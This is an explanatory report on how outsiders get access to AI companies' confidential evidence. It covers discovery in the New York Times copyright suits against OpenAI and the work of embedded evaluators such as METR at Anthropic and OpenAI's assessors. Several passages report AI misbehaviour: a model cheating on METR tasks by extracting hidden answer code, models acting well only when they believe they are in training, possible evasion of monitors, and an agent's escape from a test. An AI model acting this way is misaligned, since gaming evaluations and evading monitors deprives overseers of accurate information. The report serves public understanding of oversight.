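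The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other newspapers and groups of authors brought similar suits. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, now hears many of these cases together. Ona Wang, a magistrate judge who handles pretrial matters, decides most disputes over evidence. The newspapers wanted to know which of their articles OpenAI had used and how often ChatGPT reproduced them, and they could learn this only from OpenAI's own files.

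The first inspection terms came from a parallel case in California. In September 2024, OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for a group of authors view its training data in a secure room at its San Francisco headquarters, on a computer with no internet connection. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before shown the data to an outside party. A magistrate judge adopted the terms, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). In *Bartz v Anthropic stipulation re training data* (2025), Anthropic accepted a similar arrangement at its own offices.

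### Who may see the evidence

A protective order limits what people may do with evidence from the other side. The parties usually negotiate the text and a judge signs it. Wang signed the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) for the authors' cases on March 19, 2025. It has four levels of secrecy:

| Label | Material | Who may see it, besides the court |
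|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Ordinary business secrets | The other side's lawyers, experts, and staff who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only | Material whose disclosure risks serious harm | Outside lawyers, designated in-house lawyers, screened experts |
| Outside counsel's eyes only | Deals and negotiations with third parties | Outside lawyers and screened experts |
| Source code | Code, formulas, detailed engineering designs | Outside lawyers and up to three screened outside experts |

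The company picks the label. The other side can challenge it, and the judge decides if they can't agree.

The newspapers have a separate order, the *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025). It lets each side name up to five in-house lawyers to read "attorneys' eyes only" material, provided they take no part in business or editorial decisions. As an exception, Microsoft lets a few named executives, including the Times's publisher, A.G. Sulzberger, read its documents in this category unless they concern licensing.

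In the authors' lawsuits against OpenAI, a court order requires lawyers to investigate an expert before sharing OpenAI's most sensitive material. The expert should never have worked or consulted for a direct competitor, and should have no plans to. The order counts any company that sells or offers AI to the public as a competitor, so many of the people best qualified to read the material fail this test. The lawyers can still propose an expert who fails, but they must give OpenAI the name and the reason, and OpenAI then has ten days to ask the court to intervene. The check covers only the expert's plans at the time of hiring, and the order doesn't stop an expert from joining a rival after the case, although the duty of secrecy continues.

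Everyone who receives protected material may use it only for the lawsuit. This restriction suits a copyright case but would severely limit a safety audit. If an expert searching for novels found evidence that OpenAI had trained a model on dangerous material, the expert could not warn a regulator, because the order makes no exception for such warnings. Within 60 days of the end of the case, recipients must return or destroy the material and certify in writing that they have done so, though they may keep archives of court papers and their own work.

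### Rules borrowed from patent cases

The inspection room comes from patent litigation. Someone who claims a program infringes a patent often can't prove it without reading the program's source code, but may be a competitor of the company that wrote it. So lawyers and judges settled on a routine in which the company loads the code onto a computer with no network connection, and the other side's experts come to read it. The federal court for northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order with these terms. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the New York court had allowed inspection of ChatGPT's source code in a secure room before the dispute over training data began.

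On March 20, 2025, Wang approved the *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) for the newspapers' cases. It covers data that Microsoft holds and that was used to post-train OpenAI's models. One clause calls the inspection machines "Source Code Computers", which suggests that the lawyers adapted an older template.

Microsoft must receive each visitor's name five business days before that person's first visit. Visitors show photo identification and sign a log when they enter and leave. They can't bring phones, cameras or drives into the room. The room has a secured laptop with search tools, and visitors can ask Microsoft to install others. Microsoft must make a reasonable effort to let long searches run around the clock. Its staff may watch from outside the room, but only to check that nobody is copying the data.

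Visitors type their notes on a separate computer. They may not copy training data into the notes, but they may record statistics such as the number of matches for a search. At the end of the day, they copy the notes onto a drive while Microsoft supervises. To take out an excerpt of the data, they put it in a folder called "Print Request". Microsoft then has seven business days to hand it over or object. If it objects, the two sides must discuss the objection within three business days, and then the visitors can go to the judge.

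In a court-ordered inspection, the company being inspected is the first to check the results before they leave, but it may have to defend a refusal in court. This egress review is weaker than a data enclave's, where the official who checks the results has no stake in what they show, but it is much stronger than letting the company make the final decision.

Like an enclave's rules, these rules protect better against bulk copying than against memorization, especially since Microsoft must also provide a nearby unmonitored room with internet access, where an expert could type out a remembered method. To limit this kind of risk, California's model order for patent cases has an optional clause that bars people who have read a rival's technical secrets from working on patent applications in the same field until two years after the case ends. The order in the New York authors' case has no such clause.

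### Punishment for leaks

Anyone who deliberately breaks the New York order risks a fine or jail for contempt of court. Lawyers can also face large costs for careless leaks. During a patent lawsuit between Apple and Samsung, Apple had to give its licence agreement with Nokia to Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel. In 2012 the firm posted a draft expert report where Samsung's staff could read it, without fully blacking out the agreement's terms. The leak came to light the next year, after a Samsung executive told Nokia's negotiators that Samsung knew the terms. In 2014 a judge ordered the firm to pay Apple and Nokia about $2 million in legal costs.

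A court can punish a leak only if someone notices it. Samsung's executive revealed this one himself, but a more discreet negotiator could have used the terms without anyone finding out.

### The erased search results

In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI gave the newspapers two virtual machines (simulated computers on hardware OpenAI controlled) to search its training data. Starting on November 1, the newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching. According to their letter to the court, as reported in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Accidentally Deleted Potential* (2024), OpenAI engineers erased all the search data on one of the machines on November 14. OpenAI recovered most of it, but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't tell where in the training data their articles appeared. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reported that they had to redo the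 work at significant cost. The newspapers said they had no reason to think OpenAI had erased the data on purpose, but argued that the company was better placed to search its own data.

OpenAI's lawyers replied on November 22 and denied that the company had deleted any evidence. They said the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant only for temporary storage. They also said there was no reason to think any files were lost.

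Both sides therefore agreed that the folder structure was lost, but disagreed about who was to blame and how much it mattered. The newspapers had kept important work on a machine that their opponent ran, and a ban on removing training data makes it hard to keep a backup anywhere else. An auditor working on a developer's computers would face the same problem.

### Why the newspapers wanted so many conversations

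The newspapers first asked in May 2024 for ChatGPT logs related to their articles. OpenAI answered that it stored old conversations in compressed form and would have to unpack billions of them to search the text. The two sides agreed to use a sample instead, then argued about its size.

The newspapers estimated that only 0.001 to 0.006 percent of conversations were likely to be relevant. To measure something so rare, a sample has to be huge. If a random sample contains *k* relevant conversations, it gives the true rate to within about 1.96/√*k* either way, with 95 percent confidence. At the bottom of the newspapers' range, the sizes under discussion work out like this:

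| Sample | Expected relevant conversations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (the newspapers' first proposal) | 14,000 | 1.7% |
| 120 million (their later request) | 1,200 | 5.7% |
| 20 million (OpenAI's offer) | 200 | 14% |

The newspapers and OpenAI settled on 20 million conversations. The newspapers picked them from a list that gave basic details but no text, so OpenAI couldn't choose flattering ones. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary chats, deleted chats and those of business customers, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. OpenAI then began to unpack the conversations and strip out names, contact details and identifying numbers.

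In October 2025 the newspapers asked for the whole sample, but OpenAI had expected to search it and hand over only what was relevant. The newspapers accused OpenAI of going back on a deal, which OpenAI denied making.

### OpenAI's privacy objection

OpenAI (2025) objected that, by the newspapers' own figures, more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with their articles. In a second brief, in December, OpenAI (2025) argued that a conversation about someone's finances, immigration status or trading strategy is private even without the person's name. The users had no part in the case and no chance to object.

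OpenAI was right that removing names doesn't make people anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the searches of about 650,000 users with numbers in place of names, and reporters at the Times identified one of them, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. The risk also grows with every copy. According to TagTeam's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, the newspapers wanted the logs on a hard drive or in a private cloud, so the logs would have left OpenAI's systems, unlike training data in an inspection room.

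OpenAI proposed to find the relevant conversations with search terms and text matching, and to analyse the rest with automatic labels so that nobody would see the text. This would have exposed far fewer people's conversations, but search terms find only what somebody thought to look for. The newspapers also needed the other conversations to answer OpenAI's defence of fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. One issue in that defence is whether people use ChatGPT instead of reading the news, and a conversation can be relevant to that even if it contains no text from the Times.

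### The judges' rulings

In an *Order* dated November 7, 2025, Wang required OpenAI to give the newspapers all 20 million chat logs. Wang found that OpenAI had not explained why the protective order and the removal of identifying details were inadequate, and pointed to a California case in which Anthropic had to give music publishers a whole sample of 5 million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered that sample voluntarily. Wang refused to reconsider on December 3, and the next day extended the order to the authors.

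Stein upheld the rulings on January 5, 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The law firm Jones Walker says Stein relied on the small size of the sample compared with the tens of billions of stored logs, and on the two safeguards Wang had cited. OpenAI had invoked an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein answered that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose phones the government taps, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI. That is a fair legal distinction, but it offers little comfort to users, who did not choose to share their chats with a newspaper's lawyers.

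OpenAI also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to let it see logs from the Times's own AI tool. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times' AI Tool Logs* (2025) reports that Wang had found those logs neither relevant nor proportional to the needs of the case, which weakens the comparison.

The newspapers waited about 20 months from their first request to Stein's ruling, which is long enough for a new frontier model to be released and retired.

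The court's efforts to protect evidence also created a privacy problem. In May 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended by agreement on September 26, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025).

### Accusations of hidden evidence

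In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of its president's journal and another 88 million logs, which dated from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that Wang put off deciding whether to penalise the company.

On July 9, the newspapers again asked for penalties, accusing OpenAI of destroying evidence and of misleading them for two years about its ability to search its training data and logs (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). Before the Times sued, OpenAI had allegedly already built a database of about 78 million de-identified conversations and used it to study how far ChatGPT infringed other authors' work, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських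 прав ChatGPT*, 2026). The same report says the 20 million conversations that OpenAI eventually handed over allegedly had so much blacked out that the court called them unusable. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026).

If the database existed, OpenAI's complaints about the burden of preparing a sample were misleading. The newspapers say they learned of it in April, when an OpenAI engineer testified under oath by court order. Searching in an inspection room would not have uncovered it, because visitors there can search only the data the company has provided. A court can have staff questioned under penalty of perjury, which is perhaps its most useful advantage over a voluntary audit.

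### What the public has learned

Evidence usually becomes public only when one side files it with the court to support an argument. The New York protective order creates no presumption that such filings will stay sealed. Lawyers who file a sealed document must also file a public copy that redacts only the protected parts.

Some internal messages came out this way in September 2026, almost three years after the Times sued. In one, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from AI products that were "largely substitutive", according to Abu-Fadel's *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (2026). The newspapers also alleged that OpenAI had scraped more than 10 million articles, nearly a third of them from the Times, according to AFP's *New York Times Alleges Microsoft, OpenAI Knew Using News Content Was Theft* (2026). Outsiders can't check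 that figure because the training data and chat logs are still secret.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 both sides were waiting for Stein to rule on whether any of the claims could be decided without a trial. A settlement could end further disclosure at any point. In the authors' case against Anthropic, a June 2025 ruling disclosed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic agreed that September to settle for $1.5 billion, and the case never reached a trial, where more of the evidence might have come out.

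## METR's evaluators inside Anthropic

METR, the non-profit evaluator that studied the Hugging Face incident, works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Unlike people who sue an AI company, METR cannot ask a judge to make the company open its files.

### The October 2026 terms

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Amodei promised that Anthropic would start immediately, whatever its rivals did. He cited bank supervision as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*).

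Anthropic described the arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company hardware and a place to work, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR publishes its findings, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish.

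Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators read this material on the public's behalf and report "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Anthropic wants them to know how tests can mislead, for example when a model behaves well only because it thinks it is in training. They should also hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

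These terms expose far more know-how than the inspection rooms in the copyright cases did. The newspapers' experts searched one set of files on an isolated computer, but METR's team can ask a researcher why a training method worked. Anthropic makes bulk copying harder by issuing company hardware, because the files can stay on machines it manages. Evaluators can still remember what they learn, so Anthropic has to rely on METR's discretion and on its own right to redact.

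### Edits, vetoes and redactions

METR had already worked with Anthropic several times in 2026, and Anthropic's control over the resulting texts varied a good deal.

The largest earlier project was a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning, and wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said the companies had redacted nothing else that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

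METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. In March it read the unredacted version of a report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, so it saw what Anthropic withheld from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers both the report's argument and the redactions.

A review in May was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and had cited a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR published the original review next to an updated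 one, with an appendix on the differences, so readers can see what changed after Anthropic responded.

Readers had no such comparison in September, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) wrote the first draft of the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final text. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its comments led only to small changes in wording and method. The three reviewers had begun before the October 15 announcement and expected different terms in future.

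| Published in 2026 | What METR worked from | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May, on four companies | Internal models with visible reasoning, non-public evidence | Approve the release of non-public evidence |
| September 1, on Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of testing | Review and edit |
| October 20, on misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact |
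| November 5, on the pace of research | Eleven weeks of internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

The terms didn't loosen steadily, since Anthropic had more power over METR's text in September and October than it had in the pilot.

Anthropic made a real concession by giving up its veto, even though it hadn't used it in October. If a company vetoes a review, the public may never learn that the review existed, and the reviews that are published may be only those the company found acceptable. The public can learn about a redaction if the auditor is allowed to disclose it. METR's current terms let it disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.

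### What METR saw between August and October

The first big test of the redaction right was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI models help to build better models, which then help even more, progress could become too fast for anyone to check each model properly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for handling dangerous capabilities, therefore sets a threshold for this acceleration. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

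METR worked on the question from August 12 to October 29, starting two months before Anthropic announced the new terms. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff. Over eleven weeks, that is roughly half a year of one person's work. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

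The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but didn't use the models. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked for nor received access to them. It had tested internal models directly in the pilot. The records were probably more useful than direct testing for studying the pace of research. For instance, METR learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's employees, so it could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones.

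Access to Anthropic's private documents also let METR compare them with what the company told the public. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, Brinsa writes, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

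The interviews gave mixed evidence on how much AI had contributed to the speedup. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run.

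### What METR concluded

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on November 5. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over twelve months, that gives

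12 × 1.9 = 22.8 months of progress at the old rate,

with a range of 18 to about 34 months. The interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It came out at 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. That may mean that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

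METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but stressed how uncertain this estimate was. If the pace has doubled and the effects of the causes add together, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution.

A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, went further. She concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already passed the threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic had just told investors it "may imminently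 meet".

### What Anthropic redacted

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions targeted "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR handled this by adding a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much better training methods have become), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says that the table or a note in the text covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, but it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

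A reader can still use the table to decide how far to trust each conclusion. The report explains the benchmark estimate at some length, so a sceptic can argue with the estimate's assumptions. The 80 percent figure is much harder to assess, because outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to choose between AI and other causes. It is harder still to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, understood from the report that METR had observed no bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, and regretted that Anthropic had redacted material on this point.

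METR's statement about redactions is also informative because METR makes one every time, so readers can compare them. Jurkovic and colleagues reported no redactions two weeks earlier, and the pilot report mentioned few that mattered, so the November report is unusual.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the redactions. According to Brinsa, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

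Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. A list of the techniques that sped up its research would fit into a few sentences, and publishing it could worsen the danger METR was studying by helping every other developer accelerate. But the same reason also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and Anthropic had the final say. Only Anthropic and METR know what the passages contained, so outsiders can't tell which were dangerous and which were only commercially valuable.

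The word "narrow" in the October terms is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because a company that redacts only trade secrets can still remove most of the evidence if most of it is trade secrets.

### The case for open evidence

Cotra (2026) argued for openness in September, before the report appeared, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' statements about it are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. So Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying statements and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Readers would have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant.

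Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another's safety work. They mostly do this through publications, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than its employees do, could join the debate about standards. Everyone could judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly ones.

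Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time make complete openness impossible. But she thinks METR came close in its report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, and tells careful readers that their interpretation of that report is "about as good as mine". Readers of the November report can't interpret it as well as she can.

Much of the difference comes from the subject. Other companies can use an account of how an AI agent escaped from a test to prevent the next escape, but they learn little from it about how to train a better model. In a study of how fast a company's research is going, the best evidence about the risk could also help competitors speed up their own research. In that case, Anthropic wants to avoid the first benefit Cotra lists, that competitors learn from what a company publishes.

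Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders could repeat an analysis with secret inputs only if they had the same access as the first evaluator, and Anthropic would then have to trust more people with its secrets.

### How METR protects what it learns

In February 2026, METR described how it protects the secrets of the competing companies it works with.

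METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to siloed, and puts the level in the names of documents and Slack channels so that nobody has to remember it. Only the researchers who are evaluating an unreleased model may generate its answers or see the transcripts. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab", even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. For each evaluation, they make a secret copy of METR's code that only they can open. The silos apply to senior colleagues too. Cotra, for example, wrote about the November report without having seen the unredacted version.

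METR's policy also lists easy mistakes, including revealing names in calendar entries, talking in rooms with thin walls, and betting on public prediction markets about matters on which staff may have inside knowledge. Another mistake is admitting that METR does not have access to something. Suppose a journalist asks a researcher whether METR is testing new models from four companies. If the researcher says no to three and declines to comment on the fourth, the journalist can infer that METR is testing the fourth company's model. The same kind of subtraction exposed the shipbuilder's investment in the data enclave. New staff practise answering such questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

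The technical controls are conventional. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials, mostly from approved devices, and METR restricts which programs its computers can run. Some sensitive documents can be decrypted only on authorised machines. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year, and outside specialists advise it on weaknesses. METR also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type II report would also cover how well the controls worked over several months.

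Attackers have tested those defences. In March 2026 they stole a key that METR used to pay for public models, and ran up a large bill. In May they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems, and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) investigated with its security consultants and believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case. It called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

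The May incident is the more worrying of the two, because a small non-profit had made the kind of error that a capable intruder looks for. It is a good reason for METR's staff to work on Anthropic's machines, just as American bank agencies now let examiners read a bank's most sensitive files on the bank's own systems. A thief who broke into METR would then find notes and drafts at most. But employee-like access also means that METR's staff see much more that they could later repeat, so the rules about conversation become more important.

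### Is METR like a bank examiner?

SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, responded to Amodei's proposal on September 16, a month before Anthropic published its terms. Gyges called the comparison with bank supervisors a "malicious lie" and argued that METR does not have the independence, staff or authority to be a meaningful check on Anthropic.

The argument about METR's independence begins with its admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team on the November project had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A senior bank examiner would have had to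 wait a year before taking such a job.

Money is a weaker point. METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR could hardly test the models without using them, and in the November study it used the free allowance mostly to analyse data. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but concedes that this can't be proved. According to METR's *Updates*, it also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. This should make it less dependent on any single grant, though these donors may have interests in AI companies too.

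METR's published record is the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November it criticised the wording of Anthropic's public risk report and announced that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. An evaluator that wanted only to please its host would have left these things out. But the record can't show whether METR would have reached a harsher verdict without friends at the company, and outsiders can't see the redacted material to judge for themselves.

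Gyges is right that METR is far outnumbered. It had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November study took half a year of work to answer one question, and METR was still very unsure of the answer. Six people are enough to investigate a few chosen subjects but too few to monitor everything Anthropic does.

Gyges ranks the lack of authority last among the objections, but it is probably the most serious. METR's evaluators are like bank examiners in where they sit and what they can read. But federal law gives bank examiners their access, and they can order a bank to fix the problems they find. METR gets only the access Anthropic agrees to, and it can only publish its findings. Being able to publish is an advantage over examiners, who must keep most of their findings secret, but Anthropic can cut passages from METR's report, which a bank can't do to an examiner's.

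In the November project, Anthropic could decline individual requests, although Brinsa writes that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Such figures would help show whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so, which is one of the jobs Amodei had proposed for embedded evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, whereas a bank has no right to remove a subject from an examination already under way.

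## OpenAI's outside assessors and the dispute over shared information

OpenAI gives its outside assessors less freedom than METR's staff have at Anthropic. It has agreed to admit four organisations, but each has a set subject and sees only what OpenAI has approved for it. About six weeks before announcing these agreements, OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

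### Approval before publication

OpenAI's older contracts, excerpted in its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), gave it control over almost everything an assessor wrote. Assessors needed written approval to publish any research. Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own results from testing them, and the terms of the agreement, so an assessor needed permission to describe its working conditions. One clause let assessors disclose information under a court order, provided they tried to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

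METR worked under similar terms when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR could query the finished model and a version without guardrails, and read the model's raw reasoning.

METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, meaning the length of task (in skilled human working time) that it completes 50% of the time. But the model often cheated, such as by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither figure, and relied partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of existing ones.

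OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for secrets, and says it changed neither its conclusions nor its tone after the review. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. That warning was justified, because nobody learned whether OpenAI would keep to the understanding if it disliked a conclusion. METR had concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement.

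METR also described a problem that this kind of testing can't solve. It was reassuring that OpenAI's monitors had caught the model misbehaving, but a later model that seems to behave better may only have learned to evade them. An outsider can't tell whether it has without deep access to the company's internal systems.

### The four agreements of November 2026

On September 22, OpenAI published its plans for giving outside assessors deeper access. It wanted them to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company expected to divide the work among several assessors by expertise and wanted time to fix problems before the assessors published.

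OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named the four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints (some unreleased), training data, test results, monitoring systems, approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
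| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; later, probably, its monitors | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts, safety case documents | A report on released models only, subject to redaction |
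| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Model internals | Lessons and findings as the work goes on |

OpenAI chose the training run, and METR will choose its own searches and experiments within it. Because OpenAI chose its largest run, it had little opportunity to pick a well-behaved one.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed not to publish results about such models. Its public report will therefore have to leave out the kind of model behind much of the Hugging Face break-in. The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete findings.

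The Transluce pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, so nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation makes the final decision. Both organizations plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

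Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well improve OpenAI's models, but it will do less to help the public check OpenAI's claims about them.

### Apollo's rules on redaction and attestation

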